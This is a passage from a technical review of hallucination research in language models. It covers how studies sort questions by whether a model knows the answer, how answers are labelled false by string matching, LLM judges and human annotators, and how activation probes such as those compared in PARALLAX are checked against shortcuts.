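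They also argued that confident errors aren't noise, because the same ones recur under different prompts. For Llama on TriviaQA, the confident errors under the two prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for same-sized random sets of errors. But the least certain errors overlapped by 18%, which means that much of the consistency is unrelated to confidence.

Even so, uncertainty alone can't explain these errors. It may explain many hallucinations, but it doesn't explain why a model gives "Scholastic Inc" as the publisher of a Harry Potter book under one prompt and "J.K. Rowling", with a probability of 0.99, under another.

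### Newer and larger models

The WACK results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and newer models encode more facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) covers 4 million responses from 13 models and separates facts a model hasn't encoded from facts it has encoded but can't recall. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in its benchmark but failed to recall many of them, especially obscure facts and facts asked about in reverse. Letting a model reason before answering recovered some of these facts. Missing facts can explain only a small share of these two models' errors on the benchmark. The percentage of facts encoded would presumably be much lower for a benchmark of obscure people's birthdays.

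*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a similar result for a version of Claude that had to choose between two candidates. Separate questions tested whether it knew the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. It answered correctly about both facts for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong candidate on 19% of those. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors, while at most 5.5% of its errors came from items where it knew neither fact. The error rate on the other 24% of items works out at roughly 40%, so knowledge clearly helped. The 19% isn't comparable with WACK's 4% to 24%, because choosing between candidates requires combining facts and most of WACK's questions don't.

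### Weak knowledge in the ignorance class

WACK puts a question in the ignorance class if the greedy answer and five sampled answers are all wrong, but this can happen on a question the model sometimes gets right. If each sample has a 10% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. With ten samples it is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The greedy answer adds little evidence, because it will usually be wrong on such a question.

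| Chance that one sample is correct | None correct in 5 | None correct in 10 | None correct in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.06 | under 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.001 | practically 0 |

A 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer requires 29 samples if the model answers the question correctly 10% of the time, and 299 if it does so 1% of the time.

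The sampling temperature also affects how questions are sorted. Sampling at 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the right one-token answer a probability of 25% and a wrong one 75%. At 0.5 these become 10% and 90%, so the model has a 59% chance of landing in the ignorance class. By the same arithmetic, a model that would be wrong one time in four at temperature 1 has a 59% chance of counting as knowing the answer.

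How often this happens depends on how many questions have intermediate probabilities. Simhi and colleagues relabelled 1,000 TriviaQA questions using higher temperatures, more samples, longer answers and different examples. On average, two settings agreed on 92% to 94% of the labels. The lowest agreement, about 80%, came from prompts without examples. This suggests that the prompt's wording matters more than the number of samples.

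Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took questions that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B had got wrong and asked them again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. With ten paraphrases, the models answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once. For another 2%, they never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. Kim and colleagues class the remaining 36%, where the models did neither, as ignorance. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with those from all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But further attempts can only move questions out of the ignorance class, so Kim and colleagues treat its size as an upper bound.

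With an added instruction that allowed "I don't know", the share of questions with only confident wrong answers fell from 36% to 4%, while the uncertain share rose to 32%. The number of hallucinations from ignorance therefore depends heavily on whether the prompt allows a refusal. However, one expression of uncertainty in any attempt was enough to change a question's label, so the result doesn't show that the models usually admitted ignorance.

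### What happens when the middle cases are dropped

WACK drops only 3% to 5% of questions as middle cases, partly because it asks them with a nearly fixed prompt. It adapts its sampling test from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), which uses four grades, from highly known to unknown. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies these grades using 20 different sets of examples in the prompt. It classes 46.6% of facts as highly known, 32.4% as maybe known, 5.3% as weakly known and 15.8% as unknown. The two middle grades contain more than a third of the facts, though the facts and the model also differ from WACK's.

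Dropping questions that a model gets right only some of the time can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a model always answers 400 questions correctly, gets another 400 right half the time, and never gets the last 200 right. Suppose also that the detector scores each answer only by how well the model knows the question, regardless of what the answer is. If researchers keep only the first 400 questions and the last 200, every false answer gets a higher score than every correct one, and the AUROC is 1.0.

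In use, the model answers all 1,000 questions, and half of its 400 false answers are to the middle questions. The detector gives those 200 false answers the same score as the 200 correct answers to middle questions, so its AUROC is 0.5 on the middle questions and falls to 0.92 overall. If it flagged every answer except those to the easy questions, a third of the flagged answers would be correct, and flagging only answers to the impossible questions would miss half the false ones.

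Excluding questions that the model only sometimes gets right also makes it harder to identify what a neuron or feature responds to. In the filtered set, the model's answer is false exactly when the model doesn't know the answer, so a neuron that tracks either property scores perfectly. Only the excluded questions can separate the two properties, because they allow a researcher to compare a correct and a false answer to the same question. This affects the H-neuron studies, which keep only questions that a model answers correctly in all ten attempts or incorrectly in all ten.

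Middle cases are also more than noisy versions of the extremes. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, ordinary further training reduced accuracy on highly known facts to about 80%, and models forgot maybe-known facts much more severely. An explanation of how recall fails should cover these fragile facts.

### Popularity and recognition as substitutes

Sorting questions by the popularity of the person or thing they ask about takes less compute than sampling every question many times, but it assumes that a model knows about famous entities and not obscure ones. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested how well 36 models recognised 4,685 entities, including researchers, software tools and competition medalists. They asked each model what it knew about an entity and counted the entity as recognised only if the model gave a specific, correct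 fact that it couldn't have guessed or taken from the prompt.

Conventional measures of fame were poor predictors of whether a model would recognise a name. Citation counts explained only about a fifth of the variation in how widely models recognised researchers, and about a third in an earlier study by Li. On average, 12% of the models recognised an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, while 92% recognised a named machine-learning method. Invented people and tools scored 2% or less, so the test rarely counted a guess as recognition. Working researchers averaged 40%, which means that many were known to some models and unknown to others, a difference that labels based on popularity can't capture.

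A model may recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. Li and Shi used an open question because a model may know one fact about a person and not another, so a question about a single fact would underestimate recognition. For the same reason, judging knowledge by recognition would overestimate which particular facts a model knows. A model that can name Yehudi Menuhin's instrument may not know who his father was. Judging by obscurity can underestimate knowledge, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* attributes many errors about obscure facts to failed recall. Researchers who put every rare entity in the ignorance class would mislabel some failures that a recall explanation should cover.

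### Does answering under some prompt amount to knowing?

WACK requires six correct answers out of six before a question counts as known, while Kim and colleagues accept one correct answer in any attempt. The argument for this looser test is that a paraphrase supplies no new facts, so a correct answer must come from something the model has stored. They checked that the paraphrases did not, on average, make the correct answer more probable. They also compare these errors with a well-known human slip. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark.

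Their labels also predict which errors researchers can correct. Seven detection and correction methods, which had no access to the paraphrases, fixed about 30% of the errors they detected on questions that at least one attempt had answered correctly, and about 4% on questions that no attempt had. WACK reported a similar result with fewer methods and a stricter definition of knowledge.

The main argument against the generous test is that a model can pass it by luck. For questions the models sometimes got right, the median share of correct answers across the 30 paraphrases was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Someone who answers a question correctly one time in seven doesn't know the answer in any ordinary sense. If a model guessed a person's birth month independently 30 times, it would have a 93% chance of being right at least once. For the day and month together, the chance would be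 8%. The test is therefore far more convincing for questions with many possible answers. A stricter version would compare the model's success rate with the rate expected from guessing among plausible answers.

Sampling can also miss knowledge altogether. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how a model ranks possible answers, whether or not it produces the right one. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

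K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K is the AUROC of a score that ranks the answers to one question. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. "Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, whose answers are hard to guess. K was higher with the probe than with output probabilities in every model, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 samples.

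By this measure, a model may know an answer even if it fails to give it in 1,000 attempts. But the probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions with labelled answers, so it may detect general signs of a plausible answer as well as stored facts. Even if the probe detects a stored fact, the model may be unable to use that fact when it answers. *Inside-Out* therefore makes a good case that the activations contain information about the right answer, but a weaker case that the model knows it.

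Recording how often a model answers each question correctly, and under how many wordings, is more useful for testing mechanistic explanations than choosing one definition of knowing. If a feature is supposed to signal missing knowledge, its activity should change steadily as the success rate rises from 0% to 100%. If a component is supposed to block recall, its activity should differ between correct and false answers to the same question, a comparison that holds the success rate fixed.

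## Deciding whether an answer is false

In the WACK procedure, researchers ask a model up to 30,000 questions six times each, which can produce 180,000 answers. That is too many to read by hand, so researchers label most of them automatically. Every later test depends on those labels. If a labelling method tends to mark long answers as false, a neuron that only responds to long answers will look like a hallucination neuron.

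Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two standards for calling an answer a hallucination. Under the first, an answer fails if it contains anything the reference answer doesn't support. Under the second, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or states a specific falsehood. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris, on the Seine", the answer fails only the first standard. Researchers nearly always want the second standard for questions asked without a document.

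### Matching words

String matching, which WACK uses, searches the answer for the reference text. It takes almost no compute, but it misses correct answers that are worded differently. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question asks for something a topographic map shows, the reference is "relief" and the model answers "elevation". String matching can also accept a wrong answer that mentions the right one, such as "not Paris but Lyon" when the reference is "Paris".

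*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods with human judgments of 450 answers. One method, closely related to string matching, requires all the words of the reference to appear in the answer in order. It agreed with the human judgments less than language-model judges did, but more than most word-overlap scores did.

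Word-overlap scores give partial credit. ROUGE-L, the most common, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Its length divided by the number of words in the answer is the precision P, and its length divided by the number of words in the reference is the recall R. The score is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

and researchers label an answer false if F falls below a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, one model gave a 12-word sentence that ended with the correct year, 1813. The reference was just "1813", so P is 1/12, R is 1 and F is 0.15, which makes the answer "false". Another model answered "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, F is 0.5, and at a threshold of 0.3 the wrong answer passes. With a one-word reference, F can't exceed 2/(n + 1) for an answer of n words, so at that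 threshold every answer of six or more words counts as false.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer, and returns a label. It needs one model call per answer. Valjakka and colleagues compared seven judges and several methods that use less compute with human labels for 900 answers that three small models gave to 300 questions. The main annotator labelled 499 of the answers correct and 401 false. In the table, kappa measures agreement beyond chance and is given as a range across the three answering models.

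| Method | Kappa | Correct answers marked false (of 499) | False answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 0.35–0.47 | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word meanings), tuned threshold | 0.32–0.49 | 146 | 123 |
| Entailment model (does the reference imply the answer?) | 0.03–0.05 | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, told to flag unsupported claims | 0.02–0.31 | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, told to flag false claims | 0.62–0.78 | 76 | 47 |
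| Claude Opus 4.7, told to flag unsupported claims | 0.69–0.74 | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to flag false claims | 0.71–0.76 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B, told to flag false claims | 0.22–0.47 | 26 | 260 |

The instruction mattered more than the judge's general ability. GPT-5.4 followed the first instruction literally and rejected 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 correct answers, apparently mostly because they contained more information than the reference. Valjakka and colleagues checked whether the improvement came from the second prompt's greater length and detail by giving GPT-5-mini a short and a long version of each instruction. Both versions that asked it to look for false claims did far better (kappa of 0.71 and 0.74) than both that asked it to look for unsupported ones (0.41 and 0.31).

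All seven judges had passed a check on six simple cases, but one of them, Llama-3-8B, then missed about two thirds of the false answers. Passing a few easy cases therefore doesn't validate a judge, and neither does consistency. *FACTUM* (2026), a mechanistic study of citation hallucinations, reports that its judge's labels changed by less than 1.5% across sampling temperatures, but a judge with the wrong standard could be just as stable. The study's better evidence is a comparison on 100 judgments, where kappa was 0.68 between the judge and people and 0.71 between two people.

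### Human annotators

People are the most expensive labellers. Santilli and colleagues collected four judgments per answer, or 1,800 for a set that a judge could label with 450 calls. People also disagree. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, a second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, or 90.3%. Given how often each used the two labels, they would have agreed on about 49.5% by chance, so

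κ = (0.903 − 0.495) / (1 − 0.495) = 0.81

Agreement was lower (0.69) on TruthfulQA, whose questions about misconceptions tend to get long answers.

What "agreement with humans" means also depends on what the humans had to do. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators looked up claims that they couldn't check against the reference. Santilli and colleagues told theirs to ignore their own knowledge and judge only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. A judge could agree perfectly with Santilli and colleagues' annotators while repeating every error in the references.

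In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people re-examined existing human labels for summaries where language models disagreed with those labels. They decided that the summary did contain a hallucination in 83% of these cases in one dataset and 73% in another. The models' accuracy rose under the new labels, but this comparison favors the models because nobody re-examined the labels they agreed with.

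### Checking against the web or a knowledge base

A labeller can also look for evidence beyond the reference, which takes a search and often several model calls per answer. Robertson and colleagues reduce the computation needed to check single facts by first using a small entailment model to test whether the response states a fact from their database, and passing only the unresolved cases to a language model. The full check matched people's judgments 88% of the time. A typical error comes from their rule that an omitted fact counts as incorrect, so a model that leaves out someone's birthplace gets the same score as one that invents it.

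*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with web search answered its 1,000 short factual questions almost perfectly, which suggests that a judge with search could check such answers well. But Haas and colleagues had already used search-equipped models to remove questions with conflicting sources, so the remaining questions suit search unusually well. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), judges labelled claims from AI search tools as supported or unsupported, and agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of 102 claims. One judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

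### Cases that need a rule in advance

Careful labellers will disagree about some answers unless they have a written rule. For example, a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris, founded in 1887". Valjakka and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the date is false. Haas and colleagues count it as correct because they judge only the part that answers the question. Their rule suits a study of the model's activations as it produces "Paris", while the stricter rule suits a study of whole answers.

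Haas and colleagues grade a hedged answer by the candidate it settles on. If a model names Obama's daughters correctly but adds that it isn't sure, they mark the answer correct. If it tentatively gives a wrong name, they mark it incorrect. If it lists several candidates without choosing one, they count the answer as not attempted, so a model can't gain by listing guesses. Mechanistic studies should also record the hedge, because different parts of the network may produce the name and the "I'm not sure".

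Lucky guesses are true, so any method that checks truth will label them correct. Suppose a model knows 30% of a set of birth months and guesses the rest at random. It will get another 5.8% right by luck, so about one in six of its correct answers will be a guess. Those labels are wrong for a researcher looking for the mechanism of guessing. Asking each question repeatedly, or asking for a full date instead of a month, reduces the problem.

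**Partly right answers.** If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's two daughters, Haas and colleagues mark "Malia" alone as incorrect and "Malia, but I don't know the other" as not attempted.

**Several valid answers and faulty references.** Haas and colleagues dropped 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. The rate for the original benchmark is probably lower, because earlier steps had favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a faulty reference can make correct answers look wrong. They accepted numerical answers within about 1% or 5% of the reference, depending on size, but required an exact match for small counts. For example, they accepted 8,333 as the number of UN volunteers, although the reference was 8,282. That's reasonable for measuring knowledge, but researchers studying invented figures might want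 to count 8,333 as false.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds two similar problems in a wider range of benchmarks. Some questions have no single best answer, and some new benchmarks repeat errors from older ones. The most common problem it found was labels that favored an answer because it satisfied the rule used to build the benchmark, not because it was better.

**Outdated references** make some correct answers look wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) avoids this by using only questions whose answers don't change or that specify a date, such as "Who was the US president in 1995?"

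In Valjakka and colleagues' study, 258 of the 900 answers were cut off by the length limit. GPT-5-mini's kappa with the main annotator fell from 0.80 on complete answers to 0.53 on these, while the second annotator's fell only from 0.83 to 0.75. Most of GPT-5-mini's drop seems to be due to the answers' length rather than the cutoff. The three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The simplest rule is to regenerate cut-off answers with a higher limit. Otherwise, labellers should judge only the existing text and flag it as incomplete.

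### How refusals can reverse a conclusion

How refusals are treated can change which model or method looks better. The table uses results from Haas and colleagues for two models, and from Janiak and colleagues for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Llama answered the questions without seeing the articles. The last three columns are calculated from these results.

| Model | Correct | Refused | False | False or refused | False, among questions answered |
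|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19% | 65% | 16% | 81% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 3% | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| Llama, plain prompt | 25% | 11% | 64% | 75% | 72% |
| Llama, five examples in prompt | 18% | 22% | 59% | 82% | 76% |

Claude Opus 4 is less reliable than Gemini 2.5 Flash if refusals count as errors, but it makes less than a quarter as many errors if only false statements count. For Llama, adding five examples to the prompt seems to increase hallucination if refusals count as errors (75% to 82%) but to reduce it if they don't (64% to 59%). Excluding refusals from the total as well reverses the result again (72% to 76%), because the model also gave fewer correct answers with the examples.

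An intervention that turns false answers into refusals would not improve a model's score on the first measure, but would greatly improve its score on the second. However, an intervention that makes the model refuse everything would get the best possible score on the second measure.

Lu and colleagues included refusals in the total for invented subjects, where refusing is the right response, but excluded them when calculating accuracy for real subjects, because the model might have refused for any of several reasons. Reporting the numbers of correct answers, false answers and refusals lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

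Counting refusals as hallucinations, as Janiak and colleagues do, can also inflate a detector's score. About 27% of the "hallucinations" in the last row are refusals. A detector that recognised only the wording of refusals, and gave all other answers the same score, would get an AUROC of 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.64 without detecting any false statements.

### How random labelling errors lower the AUROC

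Suppose that a share a of the answers labelled false are really correct, and a share b of those labelled correct are really false. Suppose also that the errors are independent of the detector: among answers that are really correct, the mislabelled ones get the same range of scores as the others, and likewise for false answers. To calculate the AUROC, we compare a random answer labelled false with a random answer labelled correct. There are three possibilities:

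- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The detector ranks the pair properly as often as its true AUROC.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability ab. The pair is back to front, so the detector appears right with probability 1 − true AUROC.
- One label is wrong. The two answers are then of the same kind, and the detector's ranking is a coin toss.

Adding these up gives

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5)

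With a true AUROC of 0.90, a = 0.15 and b = 0.05, the observed value is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82. Santilli and colleagues derive an equivalent formula and point out that these errors don't change which detector is best, as long as a + b < 1. However, the errors shrink the differences between detectors, so finding the best one takes more data.

The counts from Valjakka and colleagues show how large the effect could be in practice. For GPT-5.4 with the better instruction, a is 18% and b is 10%, which would reduce 0.90 to 0.79. For ROUGE-L, a is 23% and b is 31%, which would reduce 0.90 to 0.68. These figures assume that the main annotator is always right and that the errors are independent.

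The value of a, the share of answers labeled false that are actually correct, also depends on how often the model hallucinates. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, used as a judge, agreed with human labels for 95.3% of 1,853 TruthfulQA answers. It missed 0.46% of the false answers and rejected 8.5% of the correct ones. If half of a model's answers are false, a is about 8% and a true AUROC of 0.90 appears as 0.87. If only 5% are false, the correct answers the judge rejects outnumber the real hallucinations, so a rises to 62% and the same detector appears to score 0.65. A judge that works well for a model that hallucinates often may therefore be useless for one that rarely does.

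### How errors tied to length or phrasing raise it

The formula fails when the detector and the labeller respond to the same irrelevant property. For example, if half of 100 correct answers and half of 100 false answers are long, and the rest are short, a detector that measures only length has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the labeller marks every long answer as false and labels the short ones accurately, it labels 150 answers false, of which 100 are long, and 50 correct, all short. Measured against these labels, the detector's AUROC is 0.83. Random errors at the same rate would have left it at 0.5.

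Janiak and colleagues found something similar when they scored several detectors against both ROUGE-L labels and labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge. The table gives the AUROCs for Mistral-7B on open-ended questions from Google searches, with no examples in the prompt. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. EigenScore and eRank measure how varied the model's activations are.

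| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| eRank | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| EigenScore | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |

No detector did better than counting tokens, and the scores from EigenScore and eRank correlated with answer length at 0.89 and 0.80. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, raised the AUROC under ROUGE-L from 0.85 to 0.96. A researcher using ROUGE-L labels would therefore have overestimated how well Mistral's activations reveal hallucinations. With better labels, semantic entropy went from last place to first.

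The paper says perplexity's score fell by 45.9%, but that is the difference divided by the new score. Relative to the old score, the fall is 31%, and it was an extreme case. Llama's results changed less, and some improved. On TriviaQA, for example, perplexity's score for Llama rose from 0.73 to 0.79. Including examples in the prompt, which encourages short answers, narrowed most of the gaps.

To justify trusting the judge, Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 answers, deliberately chosen because the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed on them. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.72, and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. Because of how the answers were chosen, these figures show which method to prefer when the two disagree, but not how often either is wrong overall.

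Switching to a judge doesn't rule out shared bias. The correct answers that GPT-5-mini rejected on TruthfulQA were typically hedged or incomplete, so a probe trained on its labels could learn to detect hedging instead of falsehood and still score well. Judges also make more mistakes on long answers, so the 0.63 for length in the table may partly result from judge errors. Santilli and colleagues warn of a further risk when the same language model serves as both judge and part of the detector.

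### A labelling protocol

1. **Write the rules first.** They should state the standard for "false", use at least the labels correct, false and refused, and settle the cases above with examples. Researchers can revise them on a few dozen trial answers, but should fix them before looking at any detector's scores.
2. **Have two people label the same random sample.** A few hundred answers are enough if they include short and long ones in realistic proportions. The annotators should work independently, without seeing the automatic labels.
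3. **Report agreement and both kinds of error.** This means kappa between the two people, kappa between people and the automatic method, and a and b separately. If 30 of 200 answers labelled false turn out to be correct, a is 15%, with a margin of about 5 points either way. Researchers should also check whether mislabelled answers are longer than others of the same kind, or get different detector scores. If they do, the formula can't be used to correct the AUROC.
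4. **Release the answers.** The release should contain the full text of every answer, all human and automatic labels, and the judge's version and prompt, and should state whether the model wrote each answer itself or the prompt supplied it. Companies change and withdraw their models, so rerunning the same judge a year later may be impossible, but anyone can relabel the original answers.

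## Checking whether a detector reads the model or the dataset

Once researchers have labelled a set of answers, they usually train a probe to predict the labels from the model's activations. SAPLMA, a detector that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023, is an early example. Many later detectors also run an answer through a model, take the activations at one or more layers and apply a small classifier to them.

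If a probe scores well on new answers, the activations contain information that correlates with the labels. But activations also reflect most properties of the text the model has processed, including its topic, length and style. A probe can therefore identify false answers well from these properties alone, without detecting anything about how the model produced them.

### Controls for probes

Suppose a model gets 90% of 500 questions about capital cities right, but only 30% of 500 questions about company founders. A detector that flags every question about founders and no others has an AUROC of 0.81, because 88% of the false answers are about founders, compared with 25% of the correct ones. A probe with the same score may have learned only the topic. The control for this is a question-only baseline, a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the words of the question.

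A probe that uses activations from before the model starts to answer can't use the wording of the answer, but it can still use the topic, so it may still be reading the dataset rather than the model. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) treats detection at this point and detection near the end of the answer as separate settings.

A text-only baseline also takes the answer as input. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026), from a neighbouring field, uses a classifier with 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the rate of punctuation marks. On three collections of scientific text, four formatting features (line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and dashes) were enough to score at least 0.94. Two other collections had almost no formatting differences, but a classifier based on word counts separated their texts almost perfectly. A good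 baseline should therefore cover both form and vocabulary. It should also train on as many labelled answers as the probe.

Researchers should also compare the probe with the model's output probabilities. If the model gave its false answers lower probabilities than its correct ones, the probe may only be recovering uncertainty that was already visible in the output. To show that the activations carry a separate signal, researchers would have to predict false answers better with the activations and probabilities together than with the probabilities alone.

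Researchers can check the procedure by shuffling the labels at random, retraining the probe and testing it again. The AUROC should then be about 0.5. A higher score suggests a mistake, such as using the test answers to choose the best of 32 layers, because some layer will do well by luck. This check can't reveal whether the probe relies on a shortcut such as answer length, because shuffling also breaks the connection between the labels and the shortcut.

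All the questions about one person, and all the answers to one question, should also go on the same side of the split between training and test answers. If questions about Yehudi Menuhin appear on both sides, a probe can memorise that the model is usually right about him.

The last control is own-output data, meaning answers written by the model under study. Many datasets supply a correct and a false answer to each question, and researchers run both through the model. But a model that reads a false answer it didn't write hasn't made an error. Its activations may show how it responds to a false statement, which could have little in common with how it produces one.

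### PARALLAX: 22 detectors on six datasets

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detectors using 12 open models and six datasets. It tests the full set of detectors only on Llama-3.3-70B. For the other 11 models, it tests four detectors on two of the datasets.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu divide the datasets into two groups. In HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions, the text supplies the answers. They describe these prompts as containing both a correct and a false answer. They call RAGTruth and HaluBench "live" because the model responds freely and its responses are labelled afterwards. The table gives some of the detectors' AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B.

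| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (no activations) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA (probe on one layer) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT (probe on differences between layers) | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Answer expectation (activations before and after the answer) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
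| Activation variance (across ten sampled answers) | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM (probe with an added prompt about truth) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| SelfCheckGPT (agreement among ten sampled answers) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average output probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu discount the near-perfect scores some detectors achieved on HaluEval, because word similarity alone reached 0.98 there. They also reran their own detector, DRIFT, on newly generated answers to HaluEval questions. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, though they don't explain how they labelled the new answers.

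On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. A version of DRIFT that concatenated the layers' activations instead of calculating their differences did just as well. These results give no reason to think that the change between layers matters.

They report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which is no better than guessing. But their results also include 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM. If the 0.78 is right, at least one detector worked on RAGTruth. Overall, they conclude that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from how researchers built the benchmarks.

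### Problems with PARALLAX's own design

The text baseline uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to rare words. Hussain and Kantarcioglu define the score as

s = cos(tfidf(false answer), tfidf(reference answer))

This formula gives the same result for both answers the detector has to judge, so it can't separate them. The 0.98 presumably comes from comparing the answer under test with the reference, which gives the baseline the correct answer. With "Paris" as the reference, it scores "Paris" as 1 and "Lyon" as 0, and this would work on any set of short answers, whether or not the set contained a shortcut.

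If the prompts contained both answers, as described, the model's input also included the reference, and a probe might have used the same comparison. Yet SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, so the comparison can't have been easy for every probe to use. A fairer baseline would be trained on the words of the answers, without any reference.

A larger problem is that the RAGTruth results don't show how well probes work on a model's own output, even though the answers are described as "live". According to *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), six models wrote RAGTruth's answers: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B-Instruct and three sizes of Llama-2. None of them is among PARALLAX's 12 models. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the existing answers, Llama-3.3-70B was processing text that other models had written. If they had Llama write new answers, the experts' labels don't apply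 to them. They probably used the existing ones, because the number of answers in each class is fixed (153 and 347).

The same problem affects HaluBench, where the classes have exactly 250 answers each. Its pass-or-fail labels also come from an automated judge, so a probe trained on them learns to predict the judge's verdict, which depends only on the text. An AUROC of 0.91 may mean that the probe detects false answers, or that it has learned which answers the judge tends to reject. The similar results across 12 models are also weaker evidence than they seem if all 12 processed the same answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that word similarity is at chance on live data, but it scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so text differences could explain part of the 0.91.

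The low scores on RAGTruth also don't show that activations contain no useful signal there, because the training set may have been too small. PARALLAX trained on 400 RAGTruth answers and tested on another 100, while DRIFT has 49,164 inputs. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 answers and reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89.

The label-shuffling check is also weak, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled only the test labels and didn't retrain the probe. Any list of scores has an average AUROC of 0.5 against random labels, so a flawed procedure would have given the same result. They also balanced their splits by label, not by question. TruthfulQA contributes 1,634 answers, two for each of 817 questions, so in a random 80/20 split about 80% of the test answers would have the other answer to the same question in the training set. This overlap could even lower a score, because a probe that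 has memorised a question as "false" will misclassify the correct answer to it.

Finally, some of PARALLAX's figures contradict each other. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a later check. For HaluEval, the paper gives 0.96, 0.91 and 0.64 in different places. Until someone reruns the experiments, individual scores are unreliable, including those that support the warning about supplied answers. Separate evidence also supports that warning.

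### One average difference between false and correct answers

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, asked how complicated the signal behind such probes is. They ran supplied correct and false answers from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and took the activations at the last token. They then averaged the activations for each class and subtracted:

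δ = (average for false answers) − (average for correct answers)

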